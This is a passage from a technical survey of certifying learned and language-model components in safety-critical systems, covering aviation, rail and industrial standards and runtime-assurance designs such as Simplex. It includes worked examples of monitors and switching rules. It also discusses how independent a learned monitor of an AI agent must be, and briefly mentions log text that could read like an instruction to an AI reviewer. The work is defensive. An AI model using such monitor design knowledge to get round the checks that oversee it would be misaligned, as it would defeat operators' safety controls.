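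Collins Aerospace has an issue paper for a neural network. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them, and the FAA and Collins treated it as level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its data and training, and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance. The requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger program. Darren Cofer, who wrote this account with two others, works for Collins, but the issue paper is an official document with a project number.

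It is a modest precedent. An issue paper settles what evidence will count but does not approve a product. Collins also chose an unusually convenient problem. Its network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so the developers could presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any input. The batch plant's engineers have no such program to check their reviewer against.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals of learned functions in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent AI work lists guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product.

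### EASA's two proposals

EASA began with guidance and is now turning it into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the notice covers data-driven AI and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards domain-specific requirements.

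EASA sets out its technical thinking in non-binding concept papers. The second, from March 2024, placed language models in the agency's long-term plans but covered only machine learning at lower levels of automation. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026 and said that the draft added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation".

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from a store of explicit facts and rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that EASA separates this from ordinary programs in which people write out every rule. The plant's gate, with its numeric limits and permitted valves, would be an ordinary program and could stay under conventional standards. Hybrid AI mixes symbolic and learned methods, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives language models as an example.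 Putting a hand-written gate in front of a learned reviewer would not seem to make the pair hybrid in this sense, so an applicant could still assess each under the rules that apply to it.

Ramos Silva and Burke, who built a system that lets language models fly drones, summarise how the draft covers such models. EASA would treat a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because its user has no control over how the vendor designed it. Such a component could go no higher than level D and could not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that an operational version of their own system could base its safety claims only on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping the aircraft, not on the language model.

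The part of the draft on advanced automation, or Level 3, is the most relevant to learned monitors. At this level the AI has full authority to decide and act. A person supervises from a distance and steps in when alerted at Level 3A, while no person is involved at Level 3B. EASA proposes replacing constant human attention with an "operational oversight system" that monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke report that this system must be independent of the AI "in function and technology". They compare it to run-time assurance, the approach behind the aviation standard ASTM F3269.

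A language model that reviews another language model would have trouble meeting that condition because the two would share a technology, and probably much of their training text, even if they did different jobs and ran on different computers. Yet the blog post describes the oversight system as emulating a watchful human. A simple program can do this for a limit on height or speed. For the note about the gasket on the south transfer, only a language model has a fair chance of doing it, and the independence condition seems to exclude one as the reviewer. EASA may resolve this in the final text, for example by accepting a different kind of learned model as a different technology.

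### Where a component capped at level C can sit

A cap at level C does not confine a component to level C hazards. ARP4754B lets applicants assign lower levels to the members of a protection if several of them would have to go wrong together to cause the harm. The applicant must show that they are independent, so that one mistake in requirements or development cannot defeat them all. The options go back to the 2010 edition:

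| Worst effect if all members fail | Single member | One strong member | Two equal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others at C or above | Two at B, any others at C or above |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others at D or above | Two at C, any others at D or above |
| Major | C | One at C, others according to their own effects | Two at D, any others according to their own effects |

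Suppose landing on an occupied runway would be catastrophic, and the aircraft has both the camera and a conventional radar warning. The camera's network cannot be one of two members at level B, but it can be at level C if the radar is at level A. The radar would need level A even without the camera, so adding the camera saves the radar's developers no work. The camera may still be worth having, because it could detect things the radar misses and may help the applicant meet the rule that no single failure can be catastrophic.

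If the worst effect were only hazardous, the system could rely more on the camera. The radar would need level B if used alone, but the camera and radar could both be at level C if used together. If the worst effect were major, the camera could be used alone at level C, or together with the radar with both at level D.

Each member's level must also reflect the worst thing it could cause on its own. A camera that only sounds a warning can cause little harm by being wrong. If it could also order the autopilot to abandon a landing, and a false order at the wrong moment would be hazardous, it would need level B, which is above the cap, whatever the radar did. Whether a learned monitor can be certified therefore depends partly on how much it is allowed to do.

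EASA's position may be stricter than this derivation. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA initially rules out levels A and B for learned items, and that it allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. On a narrow reading of the second restriction, developers cannot treat parts of the camera as level D once the camera has been assigned level C. A broader reading would prevent them from using the radar to bring the camera down from A to C in the first place, which would exclude learned components from any protection against hazardous or catastrophic effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that the component must meet the full rigour of "its assigned level", which fits the narrow reading better because a level can be assigned after taking the radar into account. An applicant would still want EASA to confirm in writing which reading applies.

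Language models are much more restricted. At level D, they are below the minimum for any protection against a catastrophic effect. The table would allow one alongside a level B member to protect against a hazardous effect, or alongside another level D member to protect against a major effect. EASA's draft would rule out both uses, because a member of the protection contributes to the hazard if it fails, and the draft allows a language model to contribute to nothing worse than a slight degradation. A language model could therefore protect only against minor effects.

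One provision of the proposed Issue 03 could loosen the limits for other learned components. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could get its required level reduced by one, with approval from a special EASA board. A function that needed level B might then need only C, the most demanding level ED-324 covers. The provision excludes catastrophic effects and sets a minimum level.

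### When someone else checks the output

All of this concerns AI that works as part of the aircraft, and the rules are less strict for AI that people use as a tool. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) proposed that an approved organisation, such as a manufacturer or a maintenance company, may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If it relies on outputs without such a check, it should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. The FAA's 2003 order exempted conventional tools from qualification on much the same grounds.

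For instance, an engineer could use a language model to draft tests for the landing gear warning if a colleague compared every test with the requirements and looked for missing tests. If a maintenance company used a model to find corrosion in photographs, and inspectors looked only at the pictures it flagged, they would catch false alarms but not the corrosion the model missed. The company would have to qualify the tool or have people look at the other pictures as well.

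The principle covers tools, so a plant could not simply invoke it for an agent that opens valves, but its logic still applies. The gate can fully verify that a proposed temperature is below 110 °C, so it hardly matters for that check how the agent chose the number. If the plant uses a learned reviewer for a check the gate cannot do, such as whether a transfer line is clear of people, it can require less evidence for the agent only to the extent that it has more evidence for the reviewer.

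## Machine learning in rail and industrial standards

The avionics committee is writing a separate development process for trained models. Rail and industrial standards take an older approach, using tables of recommended techniques. Each table covers one stage of the work, such as design or testing, and shows how strongly the standard recommends each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). The rail tables have a row for machine learning, while the industrial tables have only a much narrower row, and guidance on learned components is spread across a technical report, a technical specification and the coming edition of IEC 61508.

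### How the tables work

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known by its number, EN 50716, sets the requirements for railway software in Europe. CENELEC is the European committee for electrotechnical standards, and it published the document in November 2023 to replace EN 50128. The tables use five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | What a developer must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
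| M | Mandatory | No departure possible |
| HR | Highly recommended | Justify the alternative in writing |
| R | Recommended | Nothing |
| - | No recommendation for or against | Nothing |
| NR | Positively not recommended | Justify using the technique in writing |

The justification goes into the project's software quality assurance plan or a document that the plan refers to. These are some of the 19 rows in the table for software architecture:

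| Technique | Basic Integrity (below SIL 1) | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined interfaces | HR | HR | M |
| Defensive programming (checking for implausible values) | - | HR | HR |
| Diverse programming (several versions of one program) | - | R | HR |
| Safety bag (a separate computer that checks the main one's actions) | - | R | R |
| Backward recovery (returning to an earlier saved state after a fault) | - | NR | NR |
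| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | - | NR | NR |

The standard also approves certain combinations of techniques. At SIL 1 and 2, for example, a developer can combine defensive programming, fully defined interfaces and a structured design method with any one of seven other techniques. The assessor must accept an approved combination and may check only that the developer applied it correctly. If the developer justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". No approved combination includes machine learning, so a developer who uses it loses guaranteed acceptance and must justify the choice to the assessor.

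"Not recommended" is therefore not a ban. Backward recovery has the same grade, although databases routinely use it. If a signalling computer returned to its state of ten seconds ago, it would have the wrong position for every train that had moved since. A developer who wanted to use backward recovery would have to explain how the software corrects those positions, and probably could.

The rail table gives machine learning the same grade at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. In avionics, the demands on a developer fall sharply at level D, which makes that level a natural place to try a trained network. The comparable drop in rail comes only below SIL 1, at Basic Integrity, where the table is neutral about machine learning.

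### Four unsolved problems

A developer who wants to justify a learned component has to deal with four problems that CENELEC describes in an annex. CENELEC calls them hard because nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, will solve them. For a camera that looks for obstacles on the track, they would be roughly these:

1. **Complete and accurate training data.** The data must include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that the camera will meet a situation they do not represent. A network trained on cars, people and cattle may one day meet a mattress.
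2. **Verifying the trained software.** Nobody can analyse the network's structure, so testers do not know how much of it their tests have covered. They also cannot make up for this with static analysis, which means examining a program without running it.
3. **Validating what it learned.** The main advantage of the network is that it can handle cases nobody defined beforehand. That makes it hard to check whether it "has learned the correct function". It may have learned to find high-visibility jackets when its developers wanted it to find people.
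4. **Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** A small change to a picture can completely change how the network classifies it, partly because the network has learned correlations and not causes.

Making a learned component perfectly repeatable would solve none of the four problems. The first three come from the lack of a prior specification.

CENELEC does not expect machine learning to displace the existing techniques. The training program and the untrained model are ordinary software, and if the function has a SIL, both must meet the usual requirements for it. The same is probably true of the platform that runs the trained network. The existing techniques will need additions to cover the training and the trained network, and no standard yet describes these additions.

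### The 2026 amendment

The draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, which the committee circulated for comment in April 2026, does not change the grades. It adds guidance but no technical requirements, and publication is planned for April 2027. The committee says it is difficult to loosen the provisions now because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage.

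The main clarification is that the architecture table applies to functions that run in service, and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. So a supplier can have a language model draft the code for a signalling system without using a "not recommended" technique, provided the code then goes through the normal checks. The "not recommended" grade would apply if the supplier put the same model inside the signalling system.

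This also separates learned monitors that help engineers search test records, which are tools, from those that watch trains in service and can stop them, which are run-time functions. The table discourages the second kind if the function has a SIL.

AI tools have to meet the standard's existing requirements for tools, which depend on what the tool does. A code generator, for instance, is in a stricter class than an editor. The draft adds a warning about cloud tools whose models keep changing. Developers should record the version of the model and consider keeping a local copy, because they may have to reproduce a result after the vendor has withdrawn the tool.

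The draft repeats the four problems almost word for word and keeps the same grade. CENELEC has, however, dropped a sentence from the 2023 text which said that only industries without requirements for rigorous software verification were building AI into their products and processes.

### Calculating a hazard rate

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska estimated how often the finished system would fail to detect an obstacle, rather than trying to show that its developer had used the right techniques. GoA 4 is the highest grade of railway automation, in which a train runs without a driver or other staff.

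They first estimated statistically how often a single detection channel, which uses either a trained image-recognition network or conventional image processing, would misclassify its input. They then combined two channels into a module, and three modules into a system with a "three-out-of-three" voter, which lets the train continue only if all three modules report a clear track. They calculated the hazard rate from the error probabilities using a probabilistic model checker, a program that works through a system's possible states and calculates how likely the dangerous ones are. They concluded that the hazard rate of a low-speed freight train could be acceptable in specific settings, under assumptions they considered "not unreasonable".

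Some invented numbers show why the design helps. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 50 hours and each module misses one obstacle in 100. With one module, the rate of missed obstacles is

1/50 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

which is 20 times too high even for SIL 1. With three modules that fail independently, it is

1/50 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is in the SIL 3 band. None of the networks has become any better.

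Almost all of the improvement depends on the modules failing independently. If one in a hundred of a module's misses had a cause, such as fog, that also made the other two miss, the rate would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. The design also increases false alarms. If each module stops the train unnecessarily once in 100 hours, the three together will do so about three times in that period.

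The study also quantifies a network's mistakes, which safety standards avoid doing for systematic failures. Under IEC's draft of the next IEC 61508, which BSI released for comment, a developer can claim the target failure rate for a safety function by meeting all the requirements of the standard. The developer of a learned component cannot meet all the requirements, because several presuppose a specification, but can measure how often the component is wrong. A hazard rate like the one in the study is good evidence about risk if the test pictures are realistic and the channels are independent enough. It does not by itself satisfy a standard that grades techniques, so a railway supplier would have to present it as part of the written justification for using machine learning.

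### The current edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508's tables work much like the rail ones. In the current edition, from 2010, the software architecture table has a row called "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4.

This row covers only AI that helps a system respond to its own faults, and it does not ban even that, though people often cite it as the industrial ban on AI. A network that detects people near a robot does not correct faults, so read literally, the row does not cover it. The greater obstacle for such a network is the rest of the standard, which calls for developers to specify the software and trace the design back to the specification.

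ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, reviews the techniques in the 2010 tables and finds that many still work for AI. Developers can test a trained model as a black box, measure its performance, control its versions and test it again after a change. They can apply coding standards to the libraries that run the model, but hardly to the model itself, and they can formally verify small parts but not the whole.

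Traceability is much harder. The report's example is a car that has to detect every pedestrian on the road. The requirement is easy to state, but nobody can list all the forms a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. The report notes that standards for protective sensors on machinery avoid this problem by defining the detection of a person in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels or samples that return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can trace such a definition through the software whatever technology they use.

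The equivalent in the batch plant would be to define "people are working on this line" as "there is a lock on this valve". A fixed rule can check that condition, but only because the definition replaces the original question with a different one.

### Three classes of technology

ISO/IEC's report also proposes a way to sort AI components by how well anyone knows how to assure them:

| Class | Definition | Example |
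|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review the component with existing safety standards | A simple formula whose parameters engineers set by hand |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction | A network that detects people in a fenced robot cell with constant lighting |
| III | Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be | A network that has to recognise any danger on any public road |

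The class I example comes from the report. The other two are illustrations, because the report says only that deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III than class I. One component can contain parts of different classes. For example, the library that multiplies a network's matrices is ordinary code and can be class I even if the trained network is class III.

A component's class depends as much on what engineers know about it as on the technology itself, so the class can change even if the component doesn't. If researchers found a way to explain a network's behaviour completely, its developers could treat it as class I. Developers can sometimes get part of the way by extracting what a model has learned and programming it by hand. For example, if the plant's engineers found that the reviewer does well mainly because it recognises the staff's nicknames for the transfer lines,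 they could add a list of those nicknames to the gate as a fixed rule, which the conventional requirements would cover.

The second part of the scheme is the usage level, which depends on what the component does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the batch plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automated decisions | A reviewer that blocks valve commands as part of a safety function |
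| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automated decisions | A model that tells technicians that a safety thermometer may be drifting |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model that drafts tests for the shutdown logic |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | The agent, whose choices affect how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | No effect on safety, because of strict separation | A model that writes production reports on an isolated computer |

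For class I, developers can use existing standards at every level. For class II, they need a suitable set of additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III, according to the report, no suitable set is known at those levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Level D is the only level at which the component may keep learning in service.

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose a plant's shutdown system fails on one demand in a thousand. If it has to act once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If the agent's choices of setpoint raise that to five times a year, it will fail about once in 200 years, even though the shutdown system itself has not changed. This effect puts the agent at level C even if the plant claims no safety benefit from it, so an agent built on a class III language model has no recognised route in this scheme. Whatever the agent's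 class, the plant could limit the effect with a fixed rule that suspends the agent after it has caused two shutdowns in a year.

In the report, ISO/IEC accept that developers can build a monitor with AI if they take into account how independent it is of the system it watches. They list ways to make two learned components different, including separate teams, separate labelling rules, different training data and different sensors. The European aviation regulator's draft is stricter about learned monitors, since it requires the system that oversees a highly automated AI to be independent of that AI in both function and technology.

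### The third edition

TR 5469 is only guidance, but the next edition of IEC 61508, a standard that assessors apply, will use its classes. The draft of Part 1 (general requirements) that IEC circulated in February 2025 covers class I software, and also class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. TS 22440 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. It was unfinished when IEC circulated the draft, so the class II route depends on two documents with separate schedules.

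The draft of Part 1 does not list class III among the things the standard covers. It mentions class III only in a note, which explains that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A plant could therefore run a class III reviewer on a computer with a suitable certificate. The certificate would be evidence that the computer runs the model faithfully, but not that the model interprets the shift log correctly.

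Part 3, which covers software, is harder to interpret. The scope of IEC's draft, as BSI reproduces it, says the document "does apply" to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon with no verb. This could mean that Part 3 applies to all three classes, or the drafters may have left out a "not" or a reference to TS 22440 like the one in Part 1. The first reading would conflict with Part 1, and it makes little sense for class III, because the standard would require developers to use suitable methods on software for which, by definition, none are known. The two drafts also disagree on which clauses define the classes.

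The final text may have settled this. Voting on the final versions of the parts that BSI had released for comment closed on 13 November 2026. IEC then still listed Parts 1 and 3 as in development, which fits the early 2027 publication date forecast in the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions that it clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence and adds "references to external guidance", but does not state which classes the standard covers. Until publication, an applicant can plan on class I and, with TS 22440, probably class II, but should not count on class III.

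The summary of the final Part 3 also mentions guidance on "data driven systems", in a separate annex from the guidance on systems that engineers configure with data. The summary does not define the term, so an applicant cannot yet assume that the annex covers machine learning. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, which BSI also released for comment, the guide to selecting techniques is still a normative annex, so grading techniques by level will probably remain the standard's main method for software.

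### Which class is a language-model reviewer?

The class of the batch plant's reviewer decides whether it has any route under the new edition. The case for class II starts from the fact that people can usually tell what the right answer was. A supervisor who knows what happened on a shift can label a log entry as "people on the line" or "line clear". ISO/IEC's report sets out criteria for test data in situations like this, where each test has a clear expected answer. For the gasket on the south transfer, the plant's engineers would have to answer four questions:

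- Do the data include the danger at all, in the form of logs from times when a crew was working on a line?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations, such as nicknames, misspellings, jobs that overrun and entries that a later entry cancels?
- Are there enough examples of each variation, and are they diverse enough?
- Does the verdict stay the same if someone rewords the entry without changing its meaning?

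A well-run plant could do all of this. The engineers could add a statistical estimate of the miss rate, which the report recommends for trained models. The report also advises testers to include rare but serious events more often than they occur in reality. This doesn't interfere with estimating the probability of failure on demand, which counts only the occasions when there is a danger. The mix of those occasions has to be realistic, though, because a test set full of neatly worded entries would make the reviewer look better than it is.

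The case for class III is mostly about how the model was developed. The report describes two ways to gain confidence in a model trained on data. One is to analyse the finished model until its behaviour is understandable, which nobody can do for a large language model. The other is to examine its development, including where the data came from, what the developers left out and how they checked for errors. A plant that rents a general-purpose model from a vendor cannot do this either. It can test the model on the plant's own logs, which are unlikely to have been in the training data, but it cannot look for gaps in that data.

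Free text makes the problem harder. A camera in a robot cell records a limited range of scenes, but a supervisor can write anything in a log, including a sentence that happens to read like an instruction to the reviewer. Engineers would find it hard to specify the range of entries the reviewer must handle, and harder to detect an entry outside that range.

The answer seems to depend on how the plant defines the job. A rented general-purpose model used to judge whether *any* proposed action is safe looks like class III, because nobody can list the dangers it is supposed to recognise, or therefore check whether the test data include them. There is a good case for class II if the plant trains a small model on its own labelled logs and uses it only to detect whether a log suggests that someone is working on line 7. The engineers know its data, its inputs have a definable range and every test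 has a right answer. However, the small model may be less capable, and might miss a phrase that a large language model would understand.

A rented model that answers only the narrow question is in between. The engineers could meet the four criteria for test data but would have no evidence about the training, so assessors could reasonably disagree about it. The report allows statistical results to count in the justification for class III as well as class II, which helps the applicant somewhat. But this is hard to reconcile with its statement that no suitable methods for class III are known, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on that allowance alone.

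The plant could also claim no risk reduction from the reviewer. The report assigns usage level C to AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The other layers would have to make the plant safe enough without the reviewer. Strictly, the scheme has no suitable methods for class III at this level either, but the assessor would have much less to decide, mainly whether the reviewer could interfere with the other layers. The plant would still need the lock or the work permit to protect the crew on the transfer line.

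### The EU Machinery Regulation

The law may impose conditions beyond the technical standards above. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the Machinery Directive. According to its corrected text, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

The regulation lists products whose makers must involve an independent conformity assessment body. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs the independent assessment. Makers of some other high-risk products can do the assessment themselves if they follow the EU's harmonised standards, but makers of learned safety components cannot.

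A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also be designed to stay within its defined task and movement space and to allow correction at all times to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For a learned monitor, investigators could also use these records to replay a missed detection.

The phrase "self-evolving" can be read narrowly, to cover only components that keep learning after delivery, or broadly, to cover any component whose behaviour came from training. Under the narrow reading, a frozen network that detects people would be exempt from the mandatory independent assessment, which would be a strange result for a rule about machine learning. The rule would also apply mainly to components that TR 5469 would keep out of safety functions, since TR 5469 confines learning in service to level D.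 A manufacturer of a frozen component would be wise to ask an assessment body before relying on the narrow reading.

For the batch plant, the regulation would apply only where the learned component protects people from something that counts as machinery, such as a mixer or a conveyor. Other EU laws cover much of the remaining equipment, including pressure vessels. Where the regulation does apply, it specifies who must do the assessment but not what evidence is sufficient, so the assessment body would still need technical criteria for a learned component. TS 22440 is the most obvious source.

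## Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

The avionics, rail and industrial standards all require evidence about the learned component itself, such as its training data or error rate. Runtime assurance needs much less of this evidence. Engineers let an untrusted component control the system, check the system's safety during operation, and switch to a trusted component before the system becomes unsafe. The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s and did not involve machine learning.

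### Upgrading a factory while it runs

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses manufacturers' fear of changing their own software. In one example, a research department had found settings that improved a product's yield and quality, but the line manager refused to install them because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the process. Running the software on several computers that vote on the output would not have helped. A new version installed on a minority of the computers would be outvoted however good it was, and if it were installed on most of them, a bug in it would bring down the plant.

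Simplex has three main parts:

- **The untrusted controller** performs well, but nobody has verified it. In the 1990s it was a new software release, and today it might be a neural network.
- **The trusted fallback** is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. It may be slower or waste material.
- **The trusted switch** decides which of the two controls the plant.

The fallback doesn't have to give the same commands as the untrusted controller, as long as it meets the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare it to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

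They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it. Audience members could put any bug into the control software while it ran, and the control never got worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a plasma process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

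### The switching rule

The switch relies on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A system can leave this set before any harm occurs. For example, a car heading for a wall at motorway speed is still undamaged when it is five metres away, but it can't brake in time to avoid a crash.

The untrusted controller stays in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check lies in the recoverable set. In symbols, if x is the current state, T the time until the next check and R the recoverable set, the condition is

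Reach(x, T) ⊆ R.

If the condition fails, the switch immediately gives control to the fallback, while x is still in R. So at every check, either the system is certain to be recoverable at the next check or the fallback is already in control. This argument holds however the untrusted controller chooses its commands, which is why the design appeals to people who want to use neural networks.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, applies the same idea to single commands. The switch can accept a command that nobody can show to be correct if the resulting state is still within the fallback's margin. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary one used control laws from the 747 with over 25 years of use. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the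 range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle along a track at 10 m/s. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the fallback is to brake at 2 m/s². Every 0.5 seconds, the switch checks how much clear track is ahead. In the worst case, the controller accelerates at the full 1 m/s² between checks.

1. Before the next check, the vehicle travels up to 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 5.125 m.
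2. Its speed by then is up to 10 + 1 × 0.5 = 10.5 m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes 10.5² / (2 × 2) = 27.56 m.
4. The vehicle therefore needs 5.125 + 27.56 = 32.69 m, or about 32.7 m.

With 33 metres of clear track, the learned controller keeps control. With 30 metres, the switch applies the brakes, and the vehicle stops after 25 metres, five metres short of the obstacle. If the switch had braked one check later, the vehicle could have been travelling at 10.5 m/s with 24.9 metres left, and would have hit the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s.

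Checking more often lets the learned controller stay in charge for longer:

| Time between checks | Clear track needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 26.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 32.7 m |
| 1 s | 40.8 m |
| 2 s | 58.0 m |

The calculation also depends heavily on the brakes. If they are wet and slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 33.3 metres. A vehicle with 32.7 metres of clear track would then hit the obstacle even if the switch acted immediately. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a Simplex system behaves, and that the original design may not work for the changed system.

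### What the aviation guidance asks for

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269-21, 2021). Its committee wrote the standard with drones in mind but notes that it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. The untrusted component, called the complex function, can be a neural network or an off-the-shelf product whose source code is unavailable. NASA published its own recommendations in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), partly to inform the FAA.

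| Part | ASTM's requirements | NASA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An input manager checks the data and passes only assured data to the monitor | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted |
| Monitor | It continuously evaluates the aircraft, the complex function or both | It works in all foreseeable conditions, including those that disable the system it watches, and its code traces to requirements |
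| Switch | Exactly one source is in control at any time | Switching does not make the system unstable |
| Recovery function | Its output is available at the moment of selection | It is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might call on it |

*ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard by members of its working group (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), explains that the trusted parts must meet the development assurance level the complex function's job requires, so if the job needs level A, the parts that bound the function need level A too. The designer must also examine every condition in which the complex function will operate. Where the design lacks a monitor that can detect misbehaviour or a recovery function that can deal with it, the designer must add one or forbid operation in those conditions.

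In return, the applicant gets a lot of freedom with the complex function. In one of the standard's examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, an autopilot keeps learning in flight, which the draft ED-324 excludes entirely. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage both. The standard also aims to let companies upgrade the complex function with little recertification.

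Brat and Pai, by contrast, hold that a component monitored by runtime assurance must still be assured itself, because the safety of the whole system is at stake and the parts can interact in unexpected ways. ASTM's position seems more consistent with the switching rule, which does not depend on the quality of the untrusted controller. But the rule protects only against the dangers its designers thought of, and every hand-over is another chance for the fallback to fail. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard advised treating repeated recoveries on one flight as a possible sign of a faulty complex function. For a language model, Brat and Pai's stricter position would bring back the problem of missing evidence that runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

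### What NASA's proofs establish

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved the safety argument for Simplex in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. To apply the result to a particular system, an engineer has to prove three things:

- The system starts out safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can already take over.
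- While the untrusted controller runs, with checks at least every τ seconds, the system stays safe. If the monitor's condition fails, the system is still in a state that the fallback can handle.
- From any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The PVS proof then guarantees that the combined system is always safe. The untrusted controller can remain a black box, but engineers have to know the limits of what it can do. In the team's braking example, the known limit is the controller's maximum acceleration. Suppose that maximum and the braking rate are both 1 m/s², and the vehicle starts from rest 100 metres from the point it must not pass. Under full acceleration, it reaches the halfway point after 10 seconds, at 10 m/s, and needs the other 50 metres to stop. The checks can therefore be at most 10 seconds apart. If they are one second apart, the untrusted controller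 can stay in charge for the first 40.5 metres. The researchers discovered that they needed a limit on τ only when they tried the proof.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by the same team, covers three drone manoeuvres. In one, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft in a narrow corridor and has to move sideways until it has passed. Suppose the two must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 20 m/s, and the drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 50 metres sideways takes five seconds. With one second between checks, the two could approach each other for six seconds and cover 240 metres. Adding the required 50 metres, the fallback has to take over when they are 290 metres apart. The paper adds a rule for handing control back to the untrusted controller, which requires a further proof that the monitor's condition holds again by then.

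These proofs are about models, and they assume that the position readings are right, the brakes work as described and the other aircraft respects the speed limit. The researchers explicitly do not address the difficulties of using the design in an industrial system. An applicant would still have to show that the real vehicle matches the model, which is mostly conventional engineering work.

### Two neural networks with conventional protection

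*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace tried the design on an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. The preferred one uses GPS, another detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

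The system predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and chooses one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and issues these commands, along with a proof that the software is correct.

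To test the protection, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both runs the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This demonstrates the mechanism well, but a few runs provide little evidence of how often the monitors would be wrong, and Cofer gives no failure rates. Cofer also raises the more basic problem that it may not always be possible to build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. It was possible for taxiing because GPS can measure roughly what the network estimates.

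ACAS Xu uses very large tables to advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. In Airbus-led work from 2021, Damour and colleagues approximated the tables with a network, which needs much less memory. The network may sometimes give different advice from the tables, so the team backed it with a conventional safety net. Here too, the designers chose a problem with an independent source of right answers, since they can compare the network with the tables.

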